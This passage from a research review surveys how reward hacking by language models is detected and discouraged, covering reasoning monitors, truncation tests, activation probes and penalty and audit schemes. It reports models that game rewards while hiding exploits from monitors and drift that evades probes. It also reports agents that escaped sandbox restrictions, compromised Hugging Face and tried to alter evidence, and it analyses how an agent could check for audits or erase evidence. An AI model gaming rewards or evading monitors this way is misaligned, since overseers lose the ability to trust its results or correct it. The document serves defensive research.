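The labels probably matter more. Human reviewers labelled MALT from transcripts, so a monitor that reads the same transcripts has most of the information the reviewers had. BenchShield's annotators could also consult the grader's source code, the recorded outcome and the task's configuration, and some of their labels depend on facts that the transcript omits. Their definition is also broad enough to include attempts that earned nothing, such as a run in which an agent used an unprotected service in its sandbox to write an answer into a forbidden folder but still scored zero. Zheng and colleagues note that benchmarks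 disagree about whether to count failed attempts, minor rule breaches, and legitimate solutions that follow an abandoned exploit. A judge using a different definition would disagree with BenchShield's labels even if it understood the transcripts well.

Zheng and colleagues describe their small sample as 40 hacking and non-hacking runs from 26 tasks, but their error rates only work out to whole numbers of runs if there were 40 of each. If so, the judge flagged 14 of the 40 hacking runs and 25 of the 40 non-hacking runs.

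Those numbers are hard to reconcile with Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that the transcript alone doesn't contain enough signal. A judge with no useful evidence would be right about half the time on a balanced sample. This judge was right less often, and reversing all its verdicts would have given an accuracy of 64%. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large in only about one sample in a hundred, although several runs came from the same task. The honest runs seem to have looked more suspicious to the judge than the hacks did. This may have been because of the mismatch in definitions, or because the honest runs selected contained unusual but permitted behaviour.

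The transcript also contains more of BenchShield's evidence than the comparison suggests. BenchShield recovers the agent's commands and file edits from the stream of tool calls, which an ordinary transcript normally includes. In one case that BenchShield caught, the agent had to write a program that makes a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. The agent's program secretly rewrote the robot's physical model so that its parts weighed almost nothing and nearly any movement would pass. The host-side rules did not flag this. A language model identified the exploit from the submitted program and its edit history, both taken from the agent's own tool calls.

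That model had a short extract and a specific question about whether the program met the purpose of the task, while the transcript-only judge had to find the relevant passage in a whole session. Some of the improvement from 36% to 96% may therefore come from asking narrower questions, and some from letting BenchShield return an inconclusive verdict. The two figures also come from different samples.

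## Training experiments in which the reasoning does not mention the exploit

In several training experiments, the models' reasoning usually did not reveal the exploits they learned, even though nobody penalised them for what they wrote there. This is unexpected because a model scored only on its output gains nothing by keeping an exploit out of its reasoning.

### A flawed reward on the output alone

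In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of language models from the same starting weights and on the same prompts. One model in each pair learned from a reward that matched the stated task, and the other from a reward that favoured something else. Because the prompts were the same, a monitor couldn't do well just by looking for a mention of a hint, as it can in tests that add a hint to one of the prompts.

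In the first of three tasks, the prompt set a word limit (between 909 and 1,472 words, depending on the model), and the flawed reward went only to responses that exceeded it. In the second, the model split a preference score between two responses that people had rated equally good, one labelled as Gemini's and one as Claude's. The correct reward favoured an even split, and the flawed one favoured giving Gemini 0.9. The third task used LeetCode problems with ten tests each, and the flawed reward went only to programs that passed at least one test and failed at least one.

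The starting models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. By the end of training, models trained with flawed rewards hacked in 87% of test runs on average, compared with 5% for the control models. All of the control models' hacks were in the coding task, where any wrong program that passes some of the tests counts as a hack, so they were presumably honest mistakes.

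The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the prompt, the stated aim of the task and the reasoning, but not the output. It flagged 18% of the hacks. Its average g-mean² was 0.13, below the 0.25 that a coin flip would score, mostly because it flagged so little.

In the length task, the models reasoned mainly about staying within the limit, but their responses could be three times as long as the limit. Yan and Hewitt suggest that a model reasons mainly about what its prompt says and still learns to produce whatever output the reward favours. The monitor did worst on the judging task, where it scored at most 0.04 for any model. The models rarely discussed in their reasoning which company's model had written a response, and a single verdict in Gemini's favour can look like an honest opinion.

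Coding hacks were easier to catch when the reasoning was long. In some training runs, the two gpt-oss models drafted their program in the reasoning before submitting it. The monitor could find the bug by checking the draft against the problem, so the model didn't have to admit to cheating. In other runs with the same model and reward, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which left nothing to check. The score for gpt-oss-20b averaged 0.27 but varied between runs by about as much. The score for Nemotron was close to zero.

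A more capable monitor helped only where the reasoning contained evidence it could use. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.13 on average, compared with 0.04 for the older GPT-4.1 mini, and the improvement came from the length and coding tasks.

These rewards are more extreme than most real mistakes. A test suite with gaps still rewards correct programs, but here a correct program received no reward and the model had to learn to write bugs. To test whether the contradiction between prompt and reward was responsible, Yan and Hewitt left the word limit out of the prompt. The average score on the length task hardly changed (0.19 instead of 0.21). Scores fell for two of the models and rose for gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning listed many topics for the response to cover.

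The hacks were also hidden only from a monitor that saw just the reasoning. A program that counts words would catch every length hack, and a tally of verdicts would show that the judge nearly always prefers Gemini. But a developer who knew to make these checks could have built them into the reward.

Guan and colleagues found that monitorability stayed roughly level during two long training runs at OpenAI. In Yan and Hewitt's runs, monitorability stayed low while the hack rate rose, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Yan and Hewitt's flawed rewards also applied to every training problem, whereas such rewards are probably a minority in a developer's own training runs.

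### What the unflagged reasoning contained

Reasoning that a monitor clears can still contain enough information to predict the hack. Yan and Hewitt gave each trained model's reasoning to the untrained version of the same model, which then wrote the output. On the length task, the untrained models exceeded the limit in 85% to 93% of cases. Yan and Hewitt had set the limit so that only about 10% of an untrained model's responses would exceed it.

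The reasoning on this task often listed many topics to cover, and a model that follows such a list writes a long response. The monitor apparently failed to predict this. Anwar and colleagues call this kind of failure an information gap, and they had expected it to be the smaller source of error in current monitors.

A developer could build a monitor on this result by letting the untrained model continue from the suspect reasoning and examining what it writes. The developer would still need a way to recognise the hack in that output. The monitor would also work less well for coding, where the untrained models turned the reasoning into a hack 26% to 36% of the time, compared with 59% to 67% for the trained models.

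### Teaching a model to state its reward

Yan and Hewitt also tried to make the reasoning more revealing without using any knowledge of the flaw. Every ten steps of a first training run, they saved outputs for 50 prompts together with their rewards. They showed another language model the outputs and rewards for the five prompts whose rewards varied most, and it proposed eight descriptions of what the reward favoured. They then added each description to the untrained model's prompt and kept the one that raised the model's reward most. One description for the judging task was that the reward "favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality".

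They then restarted training from the beginning. Half of the attempts at each problem had the description in the prompt and half didn't. The training algorithm treated all the attempts as if the description had been absent, so the model learned to write about the reward even when nothing in the prompt mentioned it. The even split mattered because in early experiments, where every prompt contained the description, nearly all the reasoning mentioned the reward. High-scoring and low-scoring attempts were therefore alike in this respect, so the algorithm couldn't reinforce mentioning the reward.

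After this training, the monitor flagged 85% of hacks instead of 18%. The reasoning often became blunt, as in "We need to produce buggy solution". The average g-mean² for detecting hacks rose from 0.13 to 0.37. A second measure, of how well the monitor can tell which of the two rewards a model was trained on, rose from 0.17 to 0.59.

The gains were smaller than the detection rate suggests because false alarms also increased. Some were reasonable flags that counted as errors because any program that failed all ten tests was labeled honest, even if the model had announced a bug in its reasoning. Others occurred on the judging task, where the control models' description included aiming for a tie regardless of quality, and the monitor flagged reasoning that followed it as a hack. Those flags were arguably reasonable too, because every pair in the data was a tie and a model could earn full reward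 without reading either response.

The method makes hacks visible but does little to prevent them. The average hack rate fell only from 87% to 79%, and nearly all of the drop came from one model on the length task. The description may be the more useful product, because a developer who learns that the reward favours programs that fail a valid test can fix the reward and may not need the second training run. Each of these tasks had only one flaw, and one description might not be enough for a training run with thousands of environments and many different flaws.

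### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues also observed hacks that the models' reasoning did not mention. They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with a reward that ignored the reasoning, and saw such hacks in two of three environments. In BigMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. In Lean4, the model translated mathematical statements into the formal language Lean. The checker tested only whether the translation compiled, so one that merely stated "True" earned full reward.

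In both environments, the accuracy of a monitor reading the reasoning dropped sharply during training. The models wrote what looked like real work, including correct intermediate steps, and then submitted an output that used the loophole. The monitor was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so a stronger one might have done better. The BigMath prompts also included hints to make the loophole easier to find.

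Their remedy is a bonus for reasoning that makes the output predictable. The model writes 16 attempts at each problem. For each attempt, the algorithm calculates how likely the model is to produce that output after its own reasoning, and how likely it is on average after each of the 16 pieces of reasoning. The bonus depends on the ratio:

bonus ∝ ln(probability given its own reasoning ÷ average probability given all 16)

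Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.05 after each of the other 15. The average is about 0.097, the ratio of 0.8 to that average is 8.3, and its logarithm is 2.1. If the model answers −1 regardless of its reasoning, all 16 probabilities are the same, so the ratio is 1 and the bonus is zero. A developer can calculate the bonus without labelled hacks.

The formula doesn't rule out every hidden hack. A model could work out the answer carefully and then always put a minus sign in front of it. Its reasoning would still predict its output, so it would keep the bonus, but a monitor that expected the positive number would be wrong. This illustrates the theoretical result that reasoning can be informative about an output without helping a monitor.

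The bonus worked fairly well in runs that also penalised the model whenever the monitor suspected a hack. Hacking never developed on BigMath, and on Lean4 it became less common but persisted. It disappeared during training on MBPP, the third environment, where the model writes short Python programs and can hard-code the answers to two visible tests. These runs don't show how much the bonus would achieve without the penalty.

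Anwar and colleagues also had a language model rate the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility (how easily a person can follow it) and coverage (how completely it explains the answer). Legibility was almost perfect under every reward, so it didn't distinguish honest from misleading reasoning. Coverage on BigMath was 2.1 with the task reward alone and 3.3 with the monitor penalty, with or without the bonus. But the penalty without the bonus had made the reasoning more misleading, so a high coverage score doesn't rule out a hidden hack.

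A model might try to earn the bonus by copying its answer into the reasoning. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. With an ordinary prompt, the reasoning contained the answer at least twice in 4% of cases. This rose to 55% when they told the model in the prompt that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable. A judge model identified deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases with this prompt. Anwar and colleagues consider the effect on the bonus too small to matter, although their estimate of mutual information, the quantity the bonus rewards, was 26% higher than with the ordinary prompt. The copying suggests that a model aware of the bonus would adapt to it, at least superficially.

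### Comparing a model with a trusted one

Some detectors ignore what a model says about its work, an idea that predates reasoning models. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards in an Atari game and in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and blood-glucose control. In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car smoothly onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept highway traffic moving fast but left the car's passengers stuck.

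In four of the nine cases, true reward fell sharply once the network passed a certain size, so the drop was hard to predict from the behaviour of smaller agents. Proxy and true reward were usually still positively correlated, so even a proxy that tracks the true reward well can fail under optimisation.

Pan and colleagues turned this into a benchmark called Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable but not optimal, and must classify a second policy as acceptable or problematic without access to the true reward. Their three baseline detectors ran the second policy, compared its action probabilities with the trusted policy's at regular intervals, and combined the differences into one score.

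The detectors' AUC ranged from 0.45 to 0.89 across five subtasks, and each detector fell below 0.60 on at least one. The subtasks were small, with 10 to 23 policies each. On one traffic subtask, seven of the ten policies were problematic, and every detector's best F1 was 0.82, the same as flagging all ten policies would give.

A policy can differ from the trusted one because it is better. If the trusted policy is only moderately good, a detector based on distance alone will tend to flag improvements as well as hacks. Later detectors therefore look for differences that hacking should produce but real improvement shouldn't.

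### Cutting the reasoning short

Wang and colleagues measure how much of its reasoning a model needs before it can earn the reward. An exploit is usually easier than the task, so a model that uses one should be able to earn the reward early, however long its reasoning runs on. They call their method TRACE, but it is unrelated to the TRACE benchmark of coding sessions. It works as follows:

1. Cut the model's reasoning for a problem at several points, for instance after each tenth.
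2. At each cut, add the markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, which forces the model to answer at once.
3. Estimate the average proxy reward at that point. For mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers and took the share that earned the reward. For code, they generated one program and took the share of tests it passed, or gave full marks if it used the loophole.
4. Plot the average reward against the share of reasoning kept, and calculate the area under the curve.
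5. Compare the area with the average for the same model before reinforcement learning. Flag the run if its area is larger.

An honest run that can earn the reward only after 80% of its reasoning has an area of about 0.2, while a run that can earn it after 10% has an area of about 0.9.

In one of their examples, a problem about triangles formed by the corners of a cube, the prompt gave away the answer, 24, by using it as the question number. In its reasoning, the model reached −20, rejected that as clearly wrong, and then gave 24 after a "re-evaluation". But when the researchers forced it to answer after only 10% of the reasoning, long before it had calculated anything, it already gave 24. Someone reading only the reasoning might take the change from −20 to 24 for an honest correction.

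The wrong numbers planted to label hacks also showed how heavily a model could rely on the leak. One 3-billion-parameter model trained with the loophole solved 75% of problems when the prompt contained the correct number, 20% when it contained no number and 1% when it contained a wrong one. A model trained without the loophole solved about 27% in all three cases.

The table compares the truncated-reasoning test with a text monitor, a language model that read the full reasoning. The monitor was Qwen2.5-72B for mathematics and Qwen2.5-32B for code.

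| Loophole | Agent | F1, text monitor | F1, truncated-reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: answer given as the question number | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics: any negative number accepted | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Code: solution given in the prompt | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Code: any program containing "else" accepted | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.46 | 0.59 |

These text monitors are old, and a current one would probably catch more of the faulty reasoning. But a larger monitor wouldn't necessarily close the gap, since going from 14 to 72 billion parameters helped only modestly. The text monitor also did worse as the agents improved. With the answer in the prompt, its F1 score fell from 0.76 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.52 for Qwen2.5-14B, whose reasoning contained fewer obvious mistakes.

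In the main comparison, the hacks came from one model and the honest responses from another, so a detector could partly have been recognising which model wrote a response. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with responses from a single model, on problems with and without the loophole. In mathematics, the truncated-reasoning test had an F1 near 1 and the text monitor about 0.7. In code, the truncated-reasoning test had an F1 of about 0.6 and the text monitor below 0.1.

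In another experiment, they disguised the leaked answer as a small calculation, such as 3×3+3 instead of 12. The 72-billion-parameter monitor caught 65% of hacks when the prompt stated the answer directly, 90% when using it took one step of calculation and 96% when it took three. The model had to work out the harder hints in writing, where the monitor could see the hack. A text monitor therefore works best on exploits that take some effort, while the truncated-reasoning test works best on those that take almost none.

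The test can also help a developer find an unknown loophole. The researchers grouped a model's responses by their scores and asked a language model what distinguished the problems in the high-scoring group. It correctly identified the numbers in front of the questions. When they grouped the responses by the text monitor's verdicts instead, the language model didn't find the loophole.

### Where the truncated-reasoning test fails

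The test works only when the model writes reasoning that can be cut short. In the code environment that accepted any program containing "else", the smallest Qwen model stopped writing reasoning, so the researchers couldn't apply the test. The task must also require reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, a model can often guess immediately, so an early answer is weak evidence of cheating.

The exploit also has to be easier than the task. Yan and Hewitt's length task probably fails this condition, because a trained model can either exceed a word limit or keep to one without reasoning. An early reward would show only that the model had learned its task, not which reward it had learned from.

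The comparison with the starting model assumes that it was honest. If it already used hints in the prompt, the threshold would be too high and the test would miss hacks. The test could also wrongly flag an honestly trained model that had learned answers it previously had to work out. That didn't happen here, where scores for models without a loophole stayed flat or fell, but the experiments used problems that a small Llama model seldom solved.

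The computation required may also limit the method's use. Cutting the reasoning at ten points and generating five answers from each takes 50 extra answers per run, and the tester must be able to interrupt the model's reasoning. The method suits problems with a short final answer better than long agent sessions. For more complex exploits, Wang and colleagues suggest telling the model to wrap up its reasoning and measuring how quickly it does so.

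### Changing the form of an output

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, examine the score itself. Their main application is a model whose responses another language model grades. The Evaluator Stress Test makes five versions of a response with new formatting but the same content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. It makes five more that keep the format but paraphrase or condense the content. It then measures how far each kind of change lowers the average score:

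format share = drop from format changes ÷ (drop from format changes + drop from content changes)

A high share suggests that the response earned its score through formatting. For one legitimate response, the score dropped by 0.08 when the format changed and by 0.15 when the content changed, which gives a share of 0.35. For a response that exploited formatting, the score dropped by 0.31 when the format changed and rose by 0.12 when the content changed. This gives a share of 1.6, although Akter and colleagues say the share lies between 0 and 1. Such a response clearly deserves a flag, but the exact value of its share is hard to interpret.

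For agents in games and robot simulations, the test changes features such as the physics settings. An agent that loses its high reward after a small change may have been exploiting a bug in the simulator. It may also have learned the task without exploiting a bug but be brittle because it trained under only one setting.

On 1,200 human-labelled responses, about 17% of which involved gaming, the full system caught 79% of the gaming, and 74% of its flags were correct. If gaming occurred in 1% of responses, the reported false positive rate of 6.2% would mean that only about 11% of flags were correct. The full system combines the stress test with two other detectors, one of which tracks whether the grader's scores still agree with human ratings. Removing the stress test lowered F1 only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.69. When an attacker knew how the detector worked, the share of correct flags fell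 to 66%.

The method depends on the developer guessing which features a model might exploit. In Yan and Hewitt's judging task, swapping the two labels would have exposed the bias, because the model's preference should have moved with the name. But the method would not have led a developer who didn't suspect the bias to try that swap.

### Reading internal activations

One version of HACKTRACE, Jiang and colleagues' detector, uses the activations in two of the network's layers to give each generated token a suspicion score, then averages the eight highest scores. A shortcut may take up only a line or two of a program, so averaging over all the tokens would dilute its effect on the result. Another version adds simple features of the finished code and tests.

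The researchers trained and tested these detectors on 173,561 coding runs by Qwen3-8B. On new problems, the combined version had an AUC of 0.997 when comparing runs on the same problem, and it caught 99% of shortcuts at a 1% false positive rate. Using activations alone gave an AUC of 0.987. Activations were particularly useful before the agent had finished. The AUC was already 0.95 three-quarters of the way through the agent's last turn.

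This doesn't show that activations reveal hacks that leave no other trace. A language model labelled the runs by reading the finished files and test results, so it would normally have labelled a run honest if the shortcut wasn't visible there. Most of the shortcuts were easy to see. A classifier that used only 22 features of the files, such as signs of edited tests, reached an AUC of 0.985.

The choice of training labels made a much larger difference. In runs where the agent could edit the tests, Jiang and colleagues trained some detectors to recognise only successful exploits. These detectors ranked successful exploits fairly well, but on all attempts their AUC ranged from 0.13 to 0.65, and all but one did worse than guessing. Only 333 of the 2,478 attempts in the test data had succeeded. Training a detector this way labels most attempts as honest behaviour, so it learns to score them as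 honest.

### Prompted hacks and learned hacks

Nearly all of these runs came from prompts that permitted shortcuts. One prompt told the agent to make the program print "ALL PASS" by any means necessary. With a neutral prompt, only 0.9% of 4,000 runs contained a shortcut.

Training a model to hack can be difficult. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes attempts to teach Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to hack through reinforcement learning. The group varied the exploits, feedback and training settings, but the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The group considered such prompts too unlike those a coding model would plausibly see in training. Wong and colleagues' smaller Qwen model did learn to hack, but the problem statement named the function it had to replace to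 do so.

A detector trained on prompted hacks may partly learn to recognise when a model is following an instruction to cheat. It could then miss a model that normally solves problems by using the exploit. The same concern applies to the text monitors tested on *Terminal Wrench*.

The evidence from activations is mixed. Jiang and colleagues' detectors had an AUC of at least 0.96 on separate runs without the wording that permitted cheating, so they weren't relying on it. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* reports that its detectors also worked on models fine-tuned on previously unseen mixtures of hacking and ordinary examples. But those models learned from examples of hacking, and models that discover an exploit through reinforcement learning may represent it differently.

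Transfer to new exploits and new tasks was less reliable. When Jiang and colleagues left a kind of exploit out of the training data, their detectors still recognised shortcuts in the solution code, with an AUC of 0.99, but scored only 0.76 to 0.82 on tampering with tests. In a different coding environment based on MBPP, one version of the detector had an AUC of 0.92, but the version they had selected for its cross-validation results on the original data had an AUC of 0.63. A developer who chose a detector that way would need labelled hacks from the new environment to discover the drop.

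## Training experiments in which the monitor's verdict changes the reward

A model can learn to hack without mentioning it even when nobody penalises its reasoning. If the developer lowers the reward for flagged runs, both the monitor's correct verdicts and its mistakes affect what the model learns. Whether hacking then declines depends on the average reward for each kind of behaviour and on whether the monitor keeps catching hacks as the model changes.

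### When a penalty makes hacking unprofitable

Suppose an undetected hack earns a reward of g, a detected hack costs c, and honest work earns h on average, counting failed attempts. If the monitor catches a share p of hacks, a hack earns (1 − p)g − pc on average. That is less than h when:

p > (g − h)/(g + c)

| Undetected hack (g) | Honest work (h) | Cost of detection (c) | Share of hacks the monitor must catch |
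|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | over 67% |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | over 33% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | over 33% |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | over 17% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | no share is enough |

In the first row, a detected hack earns nothing, and the monitor has to catch more than two-thirds of hacks for honest work to earn more than hacking on average. Doubling the average reward for honest work, for instance by setting easier problems, halves that share, and so does a 3-point penalty for each detected hack. In the last row, the model can't solve the problem, so honest work earns nothing, and hacking still earns a little on average even if the monitor catches 99% of hacks.

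False alarms make the condition stricter because they also reduce the average reward for honest work. With a penalty of 9 and a false positive rate of 5%, that average falls from 1 to 0.5, and the monitor has to catch 21% of hacks instead of 17%.

A model in training doesn't have to calculate any of this. The condition describes which behaviour reinforcement learning tends to spread.

Training against a monitor can lower the share of hacks it catches. Suppose an undetected hack gets a reward of 3, a caught hack gets −3, and honest work gets 1. Before training, the monitor catches 90% of hacks. Nine-tenths of the hacks are of a common kind that it catches 98% of the time, and the rest are of a rare kind that it catches 18% of the time. The common kind gets an average reward of −2.9, so it dies out. The rare kind averages 1.9, which is more than honest work gets, so it spreads. Once the rare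 kind has replaced the common kind, the monitor catches only 18% of hacks.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, produced this shift deliberately. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles with three known ways to cheat, and their monitor caught every hack of one kind and none of the others. Without a penalty, the model used the detectable hack in most attempts. With a penalty, it stopped using that hack but used an undetectable one in about 26% of attempts, up from less than 3% before this training. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer hacked. The size of the penalty made little difference, as the formula predicts for hacks that the monitor never catches.

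### Severe penalties and rare audits

Under this formula, a larger penalty can also make up for a low detection rate. If c is 197 in the first row of the table, catching just over 1% of hacks is enough to remove the incentive to hack. Economists have long made this argument about crime, though offenders' limited wealth restricts the size of fines. A developer who writes an agent's reward can set the penalty as high as they like.

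Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, model agents that can hide misconduct and alter records. In their model, rare random audits deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it, the agent can't find out in advance whether there will be an audit, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward.

If the agent can erase the evidence, and doing so lowers its payoff by e, the hack earns g − e however severe the penalty is. With g = 3 and h = 1, hacking earns more than not hacking whenever e is less than 2. To prevent this, the developer has to protect the evidence, make erasing it lower the payoff more, or raise h, for example by giving credit for stopping when a task has no legitimate solution.

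An agent that can find out whether a run will be audited can hack only when there is no audit. Suppose finding out reduces its reward by k, and audits happen with probability a. Compared with honest work, the agent then gains (1 − a)(g − h) − k on average. With g − h = 2 and k = 0.5, this is positive unless the developer audits at least 75% of runs. A larger penalty doesn't deter this agent, because it never hacks when it will be audited. Gans and Holden prove more generally that rare, severe audits are the most vulnerable to an agent that investigates first.

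They also show that stronger auditing can lower the share of violators that the developer catches, because it deters some agents while those that still break the rules put more effort into concealment. A low catch rate therefore doesn't show that the audits failed to deter other agents.

Gans and Holden apply their model to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which could take away only the credit for the task. Stopping also earned no credit, so an unauthorised attempt could never score worse than stopping, as in the last row of the table. Investigators observed attempts to alter the evidence of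 the main violation, but the evidence survived them. Gans and Holden conclude that the failures were a penalty that was too small and a scoring method fixed in advance, which agents could try to learn about.

Gans and Holden's result may not carry over to common training algorithms. They model an agent that understands the scoring rules and chooses the best response, and they acknowledge that a formal penalty need not change how an AI agent ranks its options. Some algorithms also limit the effect of a penalty. Wong and colleagues used one that rescales the scores in each group of 16 attempts to a common spread. A single penalised attempt then counts as at most 3.9 standard deviations below the group's average, however large the penalty, while a single undetected hack among 15 equally unsuccessful attempts counts as 3.9 standard deviations above it. If the monitor catches only 1% of hacks,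 the undetected ones will dominate what the model learns on such problems.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that this kind of training can also change how a model treats safety rules. Baum analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. If violations still increase the agent's expected reward despite the penalties, training can favour treating the rules as obstacles to get around rather than as evidence of what the developers want. Baum gives a similar argument for motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons its way to a convenient conclusion, even if the reward isn't based on that reasoning.

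Baum argues that separate training in good behaviour may not solve this, because a model that can tell the two kinds of training apart could learn to follow the rules in only one of them. He also argues that more training can make an agent better at evading the monitor and therefore less safe. His analysis of incentives shows what training can favour, but not how often that happens.

### Realistic monitors in three environments

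Wong and colleagues tested monitors with blind spots that no one had deliberately built in. Besides the LeetCode problems, they built two environments in which Qwen3-4B learned to hack without being prompted to.

In the medical environment, the model answers a patient's question that ends by suggesting a diagnosis, which is right half the time. The model earns 1 point if it agrees with a physician's reference answer, and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient. A model that always agreed with the patient would earn about 0.75 on average. The untrained model answered correctly about 25% of the time, so agreeing was a much easier way to earn points than learning medicine. In the biography environment, the model writes a paragraph about a famous person and earns points for detail, accuracy and quality. It learned to add many invented facts, because they gained more points for detail than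 they lost for accuracy.

Wong and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems. One kind of monitor was a judge, a much larger language model (Qwen3 235B) that read the answer with a general description of reward hacking but no mention of the loophole. The other was an activation probe trained on data from other tasks. Before training, they set the thresholds for both to give a 5% false positive rate.

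With simple penalties, most training runs on the coding problems still ended in hacking, whichever monitor the researchers used. Models trained against the judge finished only slightly better at programming than the untrained model, and models trained against the probe finished slightly worse. A model trained without the loophole was far better at programming than either group.

The probe failed in two stages. The model first learned hacks that the probe already recognised poorly. Later, after hacking had become common, the model's internal activity also changed so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. Wong and colleagues measured this change, which they call representation drift, by running the probe on the original and trained models' activations for the same answers. The probe affected training only through the reward, so a developer can cause drift without training directly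 on the probe's internal calculations.

The judges became less accurate on the hacks they saw late in training. Their accuracy before training poorly predicted how much they would lose. Four judges did about equally well on a fixed set of examples, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during training and allowed less hacking. Models trained against GLM 5.1, a stronger judge, solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before giving a verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

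Testing a monitor on a fixed set of examples measures its average accuracy on the hacks that an untrained model or a researcher happens to produce. Rare hacks that the monitor misses have little effect on this average, but they are the ones that a penalty based on the monitor's verdict encourages.

### Why random errors did less harm

To separate the effect of accuracy from that of predictable mistakes, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. The 90% and 70% monitors matched or beat judges and probes of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at letting the model improve at programming.

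If a monitor's errors are random and it catches 90% of hacks whatever their form, the model cannot learn to evade it by changing how it hacks. A real monitor that is right 95% of the time may make most of its mistakes on a few recognisable kinds of hack, and the reward then favours those kinds.

A monitor with a fixed error rate can make the expected reward for a hack lower than for an honest attempt. In the coding environment, a hack earns 3.5 points, and a flag subtracts 3. With the 90% monitor, a hack earns an average of 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8. Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt earns about 1.25, based on a solve rate of 35% around the time hacking would otherwise take over. That total is 0.5 for code that compiles plus an average of 1.05 for correctness, minus an average of 0.3 for false alarms.

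The 70% monitor does much worse by the same arithmetic. A hack earns 1.4 against it and an honest attempt earns 0.65, so hacking should still bring more reward. This monitor did at least as well as more accurate real ones, but that partly reflects how badly the real ones did and doesn't show that 70% accuracy is enough.

An honest attempt earns more reward than a hack in this environment only if a monitor with random errors has accuracy above 1 − s/2, where s is the share of problems the model solves. For a model that solves 20% of problems, the accuracy must exceed 90%, and for one that solves 49%, it must exceed about 76%. Harder problems therefore require a more accurate monitor, and the developer may also find the work on them more difficult to judge.

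### Which designs helped

Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. When Wong and colleagues used an easier set of coding problems, raising the model's initial solve rate from 20% to 49%, six of ten unmonitored training runs ended in hacking, instead of all ten. Hacking also took hold about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training on the easier set made little difference, so the easier problems probably did not merely delay hacking.

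Small or infrequent penalties didn't suppress hacking. The model kept hacking and incurred the penalties, without first learning to evade the monitor. Larger or more frequent penalties suppressed hacking better but also trained the model more strongly to satisfy the monitor. With probes, stronger penalties were weakly correlated with more representation drift (r = −0.24, where a more negative drift means more evasion). The correlation between a stronger monitor signal and fewer hacking runs was larger (r = −0.65).

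At the highest setting, the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution. In 40% of those training runs, the model ended up producing only incorrect answers that the probe scored low. Wong and colleagues count this as a way of hacking the monitor. A developer who checked only for exploits of the original loophole would have counted these runs as successes.

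Screening, which discards flagged attempts, prevented representation drift in the probe experiments. It didn't prevent hacking, because discarded hacks carry no penalty and undetected hacks still earn full reward. The model could therefore still learn the kinds of hack that the probe missed from the start. With judges, screening had no benefit.

Training the probe on examples of the actual hack worked better, but it didn't prevent drift in new runs. Wong and colleagues took hacks from three unmonitored training runs, trained a probe on them, and repeated the same three runs with this probe as a monitor. Hacking never took over, and there was no drift. The probe also suppressed hacking with seven new seeds, but the drift there averaged −0.32, about the same as for the probe trained on other tasks (−0.24). The model had learned to get lower scores from the probe, which a developer who saw only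 the low hacking rate would not have noticed. Repeating whole training runs to avoid this drift would probably be too expensive for large models.

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned from coding to the other two environments. They lowered the thresholds so that the monitors flagged more, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used either a stronger judge or screening with the probe. The reductions below are relative to training without a monitor.

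| Environment | Monitor | Reduction in hacking, improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Probe | 22.4 percentage points |
| Medical | Judge | 23.2 points |
| Biography | Probe | 9 points |
| Biography | Judge | 86.2 points |

In both medical results, hacking fell to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and medical accuracy fell by at most about one point. The improved judge fully suppressed invented facts in biographies, which the original judge had not prevented at all. These results are fairly good evidence that the lessons apply beyond the problems they came from.

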